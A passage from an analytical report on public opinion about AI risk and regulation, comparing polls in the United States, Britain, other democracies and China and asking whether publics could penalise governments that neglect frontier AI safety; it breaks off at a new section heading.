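YouGov also conducted the think tank's poll, so the same company found about 75 percent with one question and 46 percent with another in the same year. The word "could" probably explains much of the difference. People who think a disaster is extremely unlikely can still agree that it could happen, while the last two questions don't count people who see a small but real risk. Overall, the polls suggest that about three in ten Americans think AI poses a high or likely risk of extinction, and that many others would not rule it out.

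Agree/disagree questions are another source of error, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, particularly if they have no firm view. This inflates support for safety tests when a pollster asks whether people agree that "the government should require safety tests for AI," and support for the opposite policy when the statement is that "companies should be free to release AI products without delay." A better question gives both positions and asks people to choose, or offers answers in both directions, as Annenberg's does. This is one reason to trust its 65 percent more than a higher figure from a campaign group that asked people to agree with its proposal.

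Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. A June Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73 percent of Americans were worried about increased use of AI (Lange and Rozen, 2026, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*). In Pew's June survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, and 37 percent chose a middle answer, equally concerned and excited. Public feeling had not changed that month. The ABC poll offered no middle answer when it asked about society as a whole, and 57 percent chose bad and 42 percent good. When Pew asked in February about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, 40 percent said negative, 16 percent positive, 31 percent equally positive and negative, and 13 percent unsure. The forced choice in the ABC poll made both negative and positive views of AI look more common.

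Opinion on the speed of AI seems firmer. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 percent did, but its share for "too quickly" was still within a point of AP-NORC's. Most of the unsure respondents seem to be people who would otherwise have called the pace about right or too slow.

Many respondents also know little about AI. In March, 19 percent of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew hardly anything about it, and 34 percent said "just some." When Pew Research Center asked people to name, in their own words, the first type of AI that came to mind, 29 percent named chatbots, 8 percent robots and science fiction, and 7 percent images and videos (*Americans and AI Topline*, 2026). A person who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may be thinking about children using chatbots for homework. Dreksler and colleagues observe that many surveys assume, without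 checking, that respondents are familiar with AI.

MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports that in a YouGov survey from late 2024, 36 percent of adults were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Learning about AI may make people more afraid, or frightened people may read more about it. Either way, the result suggests that the fear does not come simply from ignorance and could spread if more people paid attention.

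Annenberg's repeated interviews partly test whether Converse's doubts about survey answers apply to AI. The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 0 would mean the first answer did not help predict the second and 1 would mean it predicted the second perfectly. For data centers, the correlation was 0.55. Most people were therefore not guessing, though many changed their answers within four months. Annenberg did not publish the correlation for its question on regulation.

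Even an accurate poll of attitudes is weak evidence about votes. In the database that Dreksler and colleagues used, 88 percent of survey questions were about what people know or believe, and only 7 percent were about what they do. The researchers caution that someone's lack of support for a use of AI is a poor guide to their political behavior. They also found that only 18 percent of surveys used probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. The Annenberg, AP-NORC and ABC polls all did, so their samples are better than most, but they are still weak evidence about behavior.

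### Changes since 2021

Few pollsters have repeated the same question for long enough to show a trend. Pew Research Center has asked every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. It then stayed between 50 and 52 percent through mid-2026, even though the technology improved enormously over that period. Among adults under 30, however, the share has kept growing, from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in June 2026.

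Some narrower worries did grow. In Pew's surveys, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports Quinnipiac's finding that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Gallup found that attitudes toward AI improved for two years, then cooled in 2026.

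Concern about human extinction from AI has fallen and risen since 2023, with no steady upward trend. In 2023, YouGov found that 46 percent were concerned about AI ending the human race. When it repeated the question, the share was 36 percent in late 2024, 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June 2025. The later samples were only about 1,100 people each, with a margin of error of around four points, so the changes between them may be partly chance.

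Pew found that the share of adults with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62 percent in 2024 to 67 percent in 2026. The share fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats. The most likely explanation is that a Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican in 2026. Many people apparently judge the government's handling of AI by who is in charge, so their votes would shape their opinions of AI regulation.

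### Trump's handling of AI and distrust of both parties

In AP-NORC's September survey, 67 percent of Americans disapproved of President Donald Trump's handling of AI and 31 percent approved. In the October ABC poll, two-thirds disapproved and 30 percent approved. By then Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" and met technology executives who, he said, had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

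These figures reflect more than anger at lax handling of frontier AI. In the ABC poll, 92 percent of Democrats disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but many of them would disapprove of his handling of anything. People may also have been thinking of his support for data centers. Republicans' answers are more informative. Half of those who do not identify with the MAGA movement disapproved, compared with at most a fifth of those who do. Since MAGA supporters are about six in ten Republicans, roughly three in ten Republicans disapproved. If Trump's party lost any votes over AI, they would most likely come from these Republicans and the 75 percent of independents who disapproved.

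The opposition Democrats, however, have not won the public's trust on AI. In AP-NORC's survey, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, 39 percent trusted neither and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. In the ABC poll, Democrats led by 26 to 19 percent, but 49 percent trusted neither. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March found the parties nearly tied, with Republicans at 20 percent and Democrats at 19 percent (Newsmax, 2026, *Poll*). Another 33 percent said neither party was doing a good job and 24 percent said both were about the same.

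The share who trust neither party ranges from 33 to 49 percent, partly because ABC's results include no answer for people who see the parties as equal. To assess electoral punishment, people who trust neither party can be combined with those who see the parties as equal, because a voter who thinks both are equally good on AI has no more reason to switch than one who thinks both are equally bad. Together, these groups make up about half of Americans or slightly more.

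This weakens electoral punishment, since few of the people who disapprove see a better alternative. In AP-NORC's survey, at most about a third of those who disapproved of Trump's handling of AI trusted the Democrats more. Using a third instead of the half assumed in the earlier example of 1,000 voters reduces the government's loss at 23 percent salience from 3.7 points to about 2.5. The true loss is probably smaller, since most people who trust Democrats on AI already vote for them. Annenberg found that 73 percent of Democrats, but only 8 percent of Republicans, thought Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have done a better job of regulating AI.

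Distrust does not fully protect a government, because people can vote against an incumbent out of anger without expecting much from the replacement. Low trust also leaves room for a party to become the one voters associate with AI. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster who worked on the NBC survey, called AI "up for grabs." In Annenberg's survey, 24 percent of adults thought Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, compared with 11 percent for the economy. Fewer people have taken sides on AI than on the economy, so a candidate with a convincing plan might still persuade those who haven't.

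For now, many people unhappy with the government's record resemble Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who spoke to the Associated Press after AP-NORC's survey. She was frustrated that Trump opposed regulating AI companies but did not think the Democrats would do better. She said she would remain skeptical until she saw someone in Washington act.

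## What the British and other democratic publics say

About two-thirds of adults in both Britain and the United States want more regulation of AI, and very few want less. Opinion divides less along party lines in Britain than in the United States. Pollsters have also asked people in Britain and several other Western countries about human extinction, but the main international surveys that cover Australia, Japan, South Korea and India measure only general feelings about AI.

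### British fears of catastrophe

From September 13 to 15, 2026, the London consultancy Public First surveyed more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries (the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Canada and the United States) for Politico. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the results, between 55 and 65 percent in each country thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity or posed a significant or moderate risk of doing so. Between 22 and 33 percent saw a very low risk or none.

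Much of that majority chose "moderate." Across the six countries, an average of about 26 percent chose a moderate risk, while roughly three to four in ten chose one of the two most alarmed answers, including 12 percent who chose near-certain destruction. The American results, which The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) lists separately, are similar: 17 percent chose near-certain destruction, 20 percent a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The first two add up to 37 percent, close to the 33 percent of Americans who saw a high risk of extinction in the October ABC poll. People who chose "moderate" could have had anything from a 1 to a 30 percent chance in mind.

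The timing probably raised the figures. In the days before the poll, several current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic had warned that AI could kill everyone. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also came out after a week of such warnings. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reported that a poll by Opinium later in September found that almost a quarter of British adults, and about a third of those aged 18 to 34, had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the coverage. Most of them had cut down rather than stopped. These figures are self-reported, and in October YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half of Britons still used AI every week.

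British opinion had moved with the news before. In 2023, after the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, compared the danger of AI to that of pandemics and nuclear war, 17 percent of Britons counted AI among the top threats to human survival, up from 7 percent in February 2022. AI was the only threat that more people named than before, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial*. It was still far behind nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (38 percent) and pandemics (29 percent), and people were no more likely than a year earlier to expect an extinction event in their lifetime.

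Even during Britain's AI Safety Summit in late 2023, when newspapers were full of warnings about the end of humanity, only 18 percent of Britons said their first thought about AI concerned humanity's survival. Half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*. In October 2026, YouGov still found that Britons' concerns centered on privacy and trust. Many Britons say AI could be catastrophic when pollsters ask, but that does not mean they have catastrophe in mind when they think about AI.

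### British support for regulation

Opinium surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom for King's College London between April 16 and 29, 2026. *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that 66 percent said AI companies should be closely regulated even if it slowed development. This is strong evidence of support because the question included a drawback of regulation.

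The same survey is weaker evidence about frontier AI, because most of its questions were about jobs. Forty-one percent of adults said they were afraid of AI, and 57 percent expected it to cause widespread unemployment. Between a quarter and a third neither agreed nor disagreed with its general statements about AI, which the researchers took as a sign that opinion was unsettled. Someone who wants close regulation to protect young people's jobs might be content with a tax on companies that replace workers, which 53 percent supported.

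In Opinium's September poll for the radio broadcaster LBC, 69 percent of adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6 percent wanted less. Asked about the most powerful systems, 37 percent wanted to pause development until stronger safeguards were in place and 18 percent wanted to stop it altogether, a combined 55 percent. Support for a pause was somewhat below that total in the six-country Politico poll, at between 45 and 51 percent. Between 31 and 40 percent chose the alternative Public First offered, which was to continue because more powerful systems would bring great benefits. Elena Simperl, who directs the Institute for Artificial Intelligence at King's, concluded from the April survey that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI." The September polls make that conclusion hard to maintain, at least for the most powerful systems.

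The best-sampled evidence on regulation comes from a survey that the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) conducted in November 2024 for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. NatCen used its own panel, whose members it had recruited by random selection, according to its *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* Of the 3,513 people surveyed, 72 percent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025).

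People can say that laws would reassure them without minding much if the government never passes any. The survey also focused on specific uses of AI in areas such as policing, healthcare and finance, so respondents were probably thinking about fair decisions rather than systems that could escape human control.

A new Ada Lovelace Institute survey in late 2025 found that people preferred an independent regulator to letting companies regulate themselves, according to MLex's *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*. *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), a blog post about the polling, puts support for an independent regulator at 89 percent. A minister who creates such a regulator can shift blame to it, so voters may not hold the minister responsible if the regulator later approves a dangerous system.

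NatCen found that people across the political spectrum said laws would make them more comfortable with AI. In the Politico poll, caution about rapid AI development was also common among supporters of different parties, especially in Europe and Canada, but the partisan gap was clearer in the United States. A British government that neglected AI rules would therefore disappoint many of its own supporters, whose votes it could lose. Britain also seems less likely than the United States to split along party lines after an AI scandal. Culpepper identified such splits as a reason scandals lose their effect.

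### What the government's own surveys measure

The largest recent British survey is the first Public Engagement Survey by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). The department invited people at randomly chosen addresses and collected usable answers from 30,698 of them between November 2025 and March 2026. About a fifth of the adults in those households took part, so people who answer official letters may be overrepresented, but the method is much better than an open online panel.

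Almost all adults (97 percent) had heard of AI. The most common perceived benefit was easier access to information or advice (47 percent), while 74 percent were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate. The survey's headline findings on AI did not cover catastrophic risk or support for regulation. Ministers who relied on these findings could easily underestimate how the public would react to a lapse in safety testing.

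An older government survey suggests a more relaxed public. DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), the latest edition of its regular survey, covered more than 5,000 people. According to UKAuthority's *DSIT tracker shows public increasingly positive about AI*, 43 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 33 percent a negative one. The King's survey in April 2026 asked a different question and found the opposite balance, with 24 percent agreeing that AI was positive for humanity and 39 percent disagreeing. Some of this difference may be a real change in mood and some may come from the wording.

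In a June 2026 survey of adults in Great Britain by ONS, the official statistics agency, 47 percent of those aged 16 to 29 agreed that AI would benefit them, compared with 16 percent of those aged 70 and over. Men (41 percent) were also more likely to agree than women (31 percent). Older people generally vote at higher rates than young people, so British voters are probably more skeptical about AI than British adults as a whole.

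### Polls for campaign groups

In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for Control AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI systems. Perrigo (2025) reported in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* that 87 percent would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. Seventy-five percent wanted laws against developing systems that can escape their environments, 63 percent supported banning systems that can make themselves smarter or more powerful, and 60 percent supported outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI.

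YouGov drew the sample in its usual way, so the sponsorship gives no reason to doubt that the respondents resembled the public. The sponsor's choice of questions is a concern, however. Few people would object to making a company prove that its product is safe, and the proposal as reported mentions no drawbacks, such as slower medical research or other countries taking the lead. When Opinium mentioned slower development in the King's survey, 66 percent supported close regulation. The two questions concern different policies, so the 21-point gap does not measure the sponsor's effect, but it is a reason to treat the 87 percent as an upper limit.

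| Pollster and sponsor | Date | What respondents favored | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Control AI | January 2025 | A law requiring proof of safety before release | 87% |
| YouGov for Control AI | January 2025 | Outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% |
| Opinium for King's College London | April 2026 | Close regulation even if it slows development | 66% |
| Opinium for LBC | September 2026 | More regulation of AI | 69% |
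| Opinium for LBC | September 2026 | Pausing or stopping the most powerful systems | 55% |
| Public First for Politico | September 2026 | Pausing more powerful AI (range for six countries) | 45–51% |

Control AI's results on smarter-than-human systems are more plausible because other sources report similar views. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), from the American technology think tank ITIF, describes a survey in which only 21 percent of British adults thought that creating superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was a good idea. Forty percent did not know that leading AI companies were trying to create it. UKTN's *The UK leads the world in AI scepticism* (2026) also reports considerable opposition to superintelligence. But people who do not think superintelligence is a good idea may be unsure about it rather than in favor of a ban.

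Control AI also asked about the Labour Party's pledge, made before the 2024 election, to give the country's AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The institute tests companies' systems but cannot compel changes. Seventy-four percent of respondents supported this. Voters might therefore punish the government for dropping a policy they favour, but the result is not evidence that they would also punish it for breaking its word.

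In September 2026, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked the public whether the end of all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect." The question is balanced and avoids campaign wording, but it is too simple, because a person who sees a 2 percent chance might choose either answer. Politico's scale of risks is more informative, though it is longer and most of its answers describe some degree of danger.

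Pollsters also change opinion by explaining the subject. In earlier research on AI safety, Public First found that few people knew of risks such as AI-made bioweapons, but people considered these risks highly dangerous when told about them. Public First thought that alarm could rise very quickly as the dangers became more concrete. This is an example of latent opinion, but respondents heard no rebuttal, and in a campaign the government and the companies would reply.

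### How international surveys choose people

The Ipsos AI Monitor, an annual survey that covered 32 countries in 2026, relies mostly on online panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Ipsos selects among them to match the population on characteristics such as age and sex. This works reasonably well in Britain, Germany, Australia, Japan and South Korea, where almost everyone is online. In poorer countries, many people have no reliable internet connection, cannot easily read a long questionnaire or have never heard of a survey panel. Those who join tend to be educated and urban.

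Suppose a fifth of a country's adults are educated city dwellers, and 70 percent of them trust the government to regulate AI, compared with 50 percent of everyone else. The national figure is then 54 percent. If four-fifths of a survey's panel are educated city dwellers, it will find 66 percent. Adjusting the sample for age and sex won't correct this, because educated young women in Mumbai would still be used to represent young women in villages without internet access.

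Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries has better samples because Pew interviewed people by telephone in most richer countries and face to face in most poorer ones. But even a good sample can include many people who have not formed an opinion. In the survey, about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14 percent in India and 12 percent in Kenya. Many Indian respondents were therefore judging something they knew little about, so Converse's doubts about survey answers apply especially strongly there.

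Other surveys have limits too. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG also used online panels for their global study of trust in AI. The European Union's Eurobarometer interviews people face to face, but its 2024 survey on AI was about the workplace. Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a June 2026 report, about 1,200 per country on average. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, the published findings concern which countries people think lead in AI and whose systems they trust.

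### Worry, support for regulation and trust in government

People in English-speaking countries worry more about AI than people in most other countries. In the 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 62 percent of Britons said that products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50 percent. Britons were also less excited about them, at 29 percent compared with an average of 51 percent. Ipsos' *The British reserve* places Britain in an anxious group with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. The share of Britons who saw more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46 percent in 2023 to 38 percent in 2026.

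Public First found that people in Asian and emerging economies were much more optimistic about AI than those in the West. South Koreans were among the least worried in Pew's survey. But no more than three in ten adults in any country Pew surveyed were mainly excited, and in many countries the most common answer was an equal mix of excitement and concern.

Support for regulation is the hardest of the three to compare, because pollsters have rarely asked the same question about frontier AI in many countries. Ipsos asked whether companies should have to disclose their use of AI in products and services, and 85 percent of Britons agreed, compared with an average of 80 percent. Disclosure is widely popular, so the answers don't help much in identifying where the public would most resist lax rules. The Politico poll is more relevant, and it found that support for a pause varied by less than six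 points across its six countries. Each national figure had a margin of error of about two points, so their publics seem to want roughly the same degree of caution.

Trust in government varies much more. In Pew's survey, a median of 55 percent across the 25 countries had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively, while in the United States 44 percent did and 47 percent had little or none, as Futurism reported. Trust was very high in India. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, an average of 54 percent trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which compared surveys of more than 30 countries, found that Southeast Asians trusted their governments most on this and that North Americans and Europeans were more skeptical.

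Worried voters are less likely to punish a government they trust. Someone who believes ministers are handling the risk has little reason to look for missing rules and may accept their explanation for a delay. Many people in a typical country in Pew's survey may be in this position, since most had some trust in their government and few were mainly excited about AI. In India, trust is high but most people know little about AI, so a lax government would face even less pressure. High trust can also make a failure more damaging. If an AI system caused a disaster after ministers had said it was safe, people who had believed them might feel more betrayed than people who had expected nothing.

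The United States is the clearest case of high worry and low trust. Worry is also high in Britain, which belongs to a region where trust is generally lower, but trust in government there is harder to judge because British surveys cover trust in companies more than trust in ministers. In Control AI's poll, only 9 percent of Britons trusted technology executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation. A government that left safety to technology companies' voluntary promises would therefore be relying on people the public distrusts.

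Voters who distrust their government may still not punish it, because they may trust the opposition no more, as in the United States. National averages also can't show whether the worried and the distrustful are the same people. In a country where half the public is worried and half distrusts the government, the two groups could overlap completely or not at all.

Voters may also excuse lax rules if they think their country is behind. In 11 of the 15 countries in Public First's June report, including Britain, France and Canada, a clear majority thought China had overtaken the United States in AI. A British minister could argue that strict rules would leave the country further behind, but a worried voter could reply that Britain won't win the AI race anyway, so it would lose little by putting safety first.

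### Countries without a question about catastrophe

The Politico poll compares fears of human extinction in only six countries, three of them in the European Union. The Ipsos and Pew surveys include Australia, Japan, South Korea and India, but their questions cover nervousness, excitement, benefits and trust, not mass death or loss of human control. The international surveys therefore contain no usable measure of concern about catastrophic AI risk for those four countries or for most members of the European Union.

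General nervousness about AI is a poor measure of concern about frontier risk. In the Ipsos survey, 56 percent of Britons expected AI to make the job market worse over the next three to five years, and anxiety about work could explain much of their unease. An Australian who is nervous about AI may be thinking of scams, and an Indian who is excited about it may never have heard that its developers consider it dangerous. Neither answer is a good guide to how that person would react if the government ignored a warning that an AI system could help make a pathogen.

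## What the Chinese public thinks and how it could impose a cost

In surveys, people in China are among the most excited in the world about AI, and they trust their government far more than Americans trust theirs. China has no competitive national elections, so citizens who thought the government had been careless with frontier AI could not vote it out. They could still complain online or protest, and the leadership has sometimes changed a policy soon after people did. Senior members of the Communist Party could in principle remove a leader, though probably for their own reasons.

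### Excitement, trust and worry about work

Every recent survey shows a wide gap between Chinese and American opinion on AI. The figures below come from The Star's *Where are China’s AI doomers?*, a New York Times article from March 2026 that draws on the KPMG and Melbourne study, and from *Zakaj Kitajsko manj skrbi distopija umetne inteligence kot ZDA?*, a Slovenian account of CNN's reporting.

| What respondents said | Survey | China | United States |
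|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and services excite them | Ipsos, 2026 | 83% | 33% |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | KPMG and Melbourne, 2025 | 69% | 35% |
| They trust their own government to do the right thing | Edelman | 86% | 39% |
| They use AI at least once a week | Morgan Stanley | 80% | 54% |

Some optimism about AI is normal outside the English-speaking countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. According to Báo Mới's *Phương Tây lo AI hủy diệt thế giới*, Gallup found that 93 percent of Chinese respondents expected AI to improve daily life, the highest share anywhere.

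Chinese people can be excited about AI without fully trusting it. Ipsos (2026) found that 79 percent of Chinese respondents use AI tools even though they do not always trust them, the highest share in the Asia-Pacific markets it surveyed. These figures come mostly from online panels, which tend to overrepresent educated city dwellers.

Work is the most common source of unease. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* cites a 2025 report in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, in which about 72 percent of young respondents worried about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology." The wording combines two worries, and with youth unemployment close to 17 percent, many respondents may have been thinking mainly of employment. The evidence is clearer in a survey of more than 3,000 internet users by the technology company Tencent, in which nearly 80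 percent feared that AI would make their professional skills less valuable.

### What surveys have found about severe risk

In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two leading universities. Eighty percent thought AI would do more good than harm, and 85.3 percent thought the Chinese government should regulate it. The students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Seventeen percent were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64 percent were not. Thirty-five percent supported a worldwide six-month pause in developing large AI systems, and 43 percent opposed one.

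When the students ranked the risks of AI against one another, however, existential risk received the second-most first-choice votes, behind surveillance and loss of privacy. In a similar survey the year before, American adults had also ranked AI last among possible causes of extinction, so the students' low ranking of AI was not unique to China.

This survey is now mainly of historical interest. The students answered before the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model that made it famous in January 2025, and well before American AI researchers issued public warnings in September 2026. They were also a small elite whose views may have differed from those of factory workers or farmers. Support for state regulation is an easy answer to give in a country whose government has regulated AI since 2021.

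*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes toward military AI in nine countries, has a more recent Chinese sample of about 900 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint, they averaged 5.24 on questions about AI's benefits and 4.56 on questions about its risks, so on average they saw both. Their average agreement that machines must never decide matters of life and death without human control was 5.49. But when rating how appropriate it was for an AI defense system to destroy enemy units without human intervention, they gave an average of 4.98, which is above the midpoint. Many of them seem to support human control in general but to be willing to set it aside in a particular case.

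Neither survey gives a good estimate of how many Chinese adults now fear an AI catastrophe, because one covered only elite students and the other was about weapons. A fair guess is that the fear is less common than in the United States, but the size of the gap is unknown.

### Whether the optimism is sincere

Much of the enthusiasm is probably real. The Times article describes driverless taxis in more than a dozen cities, medical chatbots that save patients from queuing, and leading AI models that are free to use. Bai Guo, a business professor in Shanghai, said that people find these things useful and that dangers such as unemployment still feel remote. Many Chinese adults have also become much richer during decades of rapid technological change. The technology writer Afra Wang gave the example of her grandmother, who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now shops on her phone.

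An essay in the magazine Asterisk interprets the same polls as partly a sign of fear. More than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, and those who failed to adapt got little help and were often blamed. The essay uses the anthropologist Xiang Biao's idea of a "last bus" mentality, the belief that anyone who misses the current opportunity will be left behind for good. People rushed to learn English, then coding, and in 2023 more than 250,000 paid for basic AI courses. The essay cites a survey in which 95 percent of respondents were willing to accept AI and 49 percent believed it would replace jobs. People who expect to become unemployable without AI may well tell pollsters that it is beneficial.

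Both interpretations suggest that the public would put little pressure on the government. Enthusiasts have nothing to complain about, while frightened workers do but, according to the essay, learned from the layoffs to adapt because they could not change the policy. These workers could become a problem for the government if adapting stopped working, for example if graduates who had spent years learning to use AI still could not find jobs.

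Censorship also affects what survey respondents know, so they can answer sincerely and still have heard little about what has gone wrong with AI. According to the Times, posts about autonomous-driving crashes have drawn wide attention online before censors removed them, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. Meanwhile, Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) publicized a survey finding that 69 percent of Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and suggested that stronger legal safeguards were one reason.

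Some survey answers may not be sincere. Corvino and Li's respondents were anonymous, but to be paid they had to provide their ID on WeChat, China's main messaging app. The researchers warned that students might have given the answers they thought the state wanted, especially on regulation.

Researchers can test for hidden opinions with a list experiment. They divide respondents at random into two groups. The first group sees, for example, four harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. The second group does the same with those four plus a sensitive one, such as "I think the government hides AI accidents." If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.4, about 40 percent of the second group agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has revealed which statements they chose. The method is less precise than asking directly. With 500 people in each group and a standard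 deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question to all 1,000. It also doesn't protect anyone who agrees with all five statements, since a total of five reveals their answer to the sensitive one.

*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) used this method. Direct questions usually find that more than 90 percent of Chinese citizens support the Party or the government. The list experiments found 50 to 70 percent support for the Party, which the paper describes as an upper limit. If people overstated their trust in the government by the same 20 to 40 points in Edelman's survey, the true share would be 46 to 66 percent. This estimate is rough because the questions differ, but even its low end is above the 39 percent in the United States. Answers about AI itself are probably more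 honest, since people risk little by admitting that chatbots make them nervous.

### Audience costs without elections

Fearon expected democracies to have stronger domestic audiences. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that many dictators also have an audience to fear, made up of the officials, generals or party leaders who can remove them. For such an audience to make a leader's threats more believable, its members must be able to act together against him, which is difficult if he controls their careers and the security services. They must also think worse of a leader who backs down from a threat than of one who never made it. Finally, foreign governments must be able to see that the leader is at risk.

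Weeks tested the argument using military disputes, comparing how often states resisted threats from different kinds of government. Threats from single-party regimes were about as effective as those from democracies, while threats from personalist dictators, who face no independent elite, were less effective. In the Soviet Union, a single-party regime, Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and their complaints included his handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

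China is also a single-party state, but Xi Jinping ended the presidential term limit in 2018 and has filled the top of the Party with allies, so it may now be closer to the personalist type. Outsiders see very little of what its leaders say to one another. Both make it harder for the Party elite to make a Chinese promise on AI credible.

The Chinese public can also affect how the government handles disputes with other states. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argued that the government uses anti-foreign protests to signal its resolve. The crowd may turn on the government, and protests become harder to stop the longer they continue, so allowing them shows other states that concessions would be politically risky. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the authorities let students demonstrate. In 2001,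 after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, they prevented protests, which made the dispute easier to settle.

In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) looked for the same kind of public reaction in two survey experiments in China. One described a hypothetical crisis, and the other selectively reminded people of recent events in China's territorial disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of vague threats that the government did not carry out, and approval also rose when the government promised future success to justify restraint or recalled past injustice by foreign powers. Li and Chen (2021), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Costs in an Authoritarian Regime*, also found that Chinese respondents disapproved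 of empty threats, and attributed this to concern for the country's reputation.

These results suggest that Chinese citizens can object to a broken commitment much as voters elsewhere do, although the experiments were about force and territory, not AI. They also suggest that the government could avoid a backlash over a broken AI pledge by presenting foreign complaints as another attempt to hold the country back. Disapproval harms leaders only if it becomes visible or they fear that it will.

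### The end of zero-Covid

For almost three years the Chinese government tried to stop every outbreak of Covid-19 with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. On November 24, 2022, according to the official count, ten people died in an apartment building fire in Ürümqi, a city that had been under restrictions for months. Many people believed that Covid barriers had delayed the rescue, which officials denied. Over the next few days, people protested in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and other cities and on many university campuses. Some held up blank sheets of paper to mock censorship, and a few in Shanghai called for Xi to step down.

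The police quickly stopped the gatherings and detained some participants. On December 7, thirteen days after the fire, the government abandoned most of the policy. It allowed people with mild infections to isolate at home and ended most testing requirements. European officials said Xi had told a visiting European leader that the protesters were mainly students frustrated after three years of the pandemic.

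Given the timing, the protests probably hastened the change, but the leadership had other reasons for it. It had already eased some rules on November 11. The Omicron variant was spreading faster than officials could trace it, daily cases had reached record levels, and local governments were running short of money for testing. An orderly retreat was probably coming anyway, but the protests may explain why the change was so sudden and why it began just before winter, when hospitals were least prepared.

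No senior leader lost his position over the zero-COVID policy. Li Qiang, who oversaw Shanghai's harsh lockdown in spring 2022, became premier in March 2023. The public forced or hastened a change of policy but did not punish the people responsible for the old one. The episode is therefore good evidence that leaders respond to unrest, but weak evidence of an audience cost in Fearon's sense.

In January 2022, Edelman reported that 91 percent of its Chinese respondents trusted their government, five points more than in the recent survey. Nationwide protests still broke out within a year, so high reported trust does not rule them out.

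The protesters were also asking for fewer restrictions. The lockdowns affected their homes and wages every day, and everyone knew who had imposed them. If a government neglected frontier AI testing, people would feel no effect until something went wrong.

### Driver assistance after the Xiaomi crash

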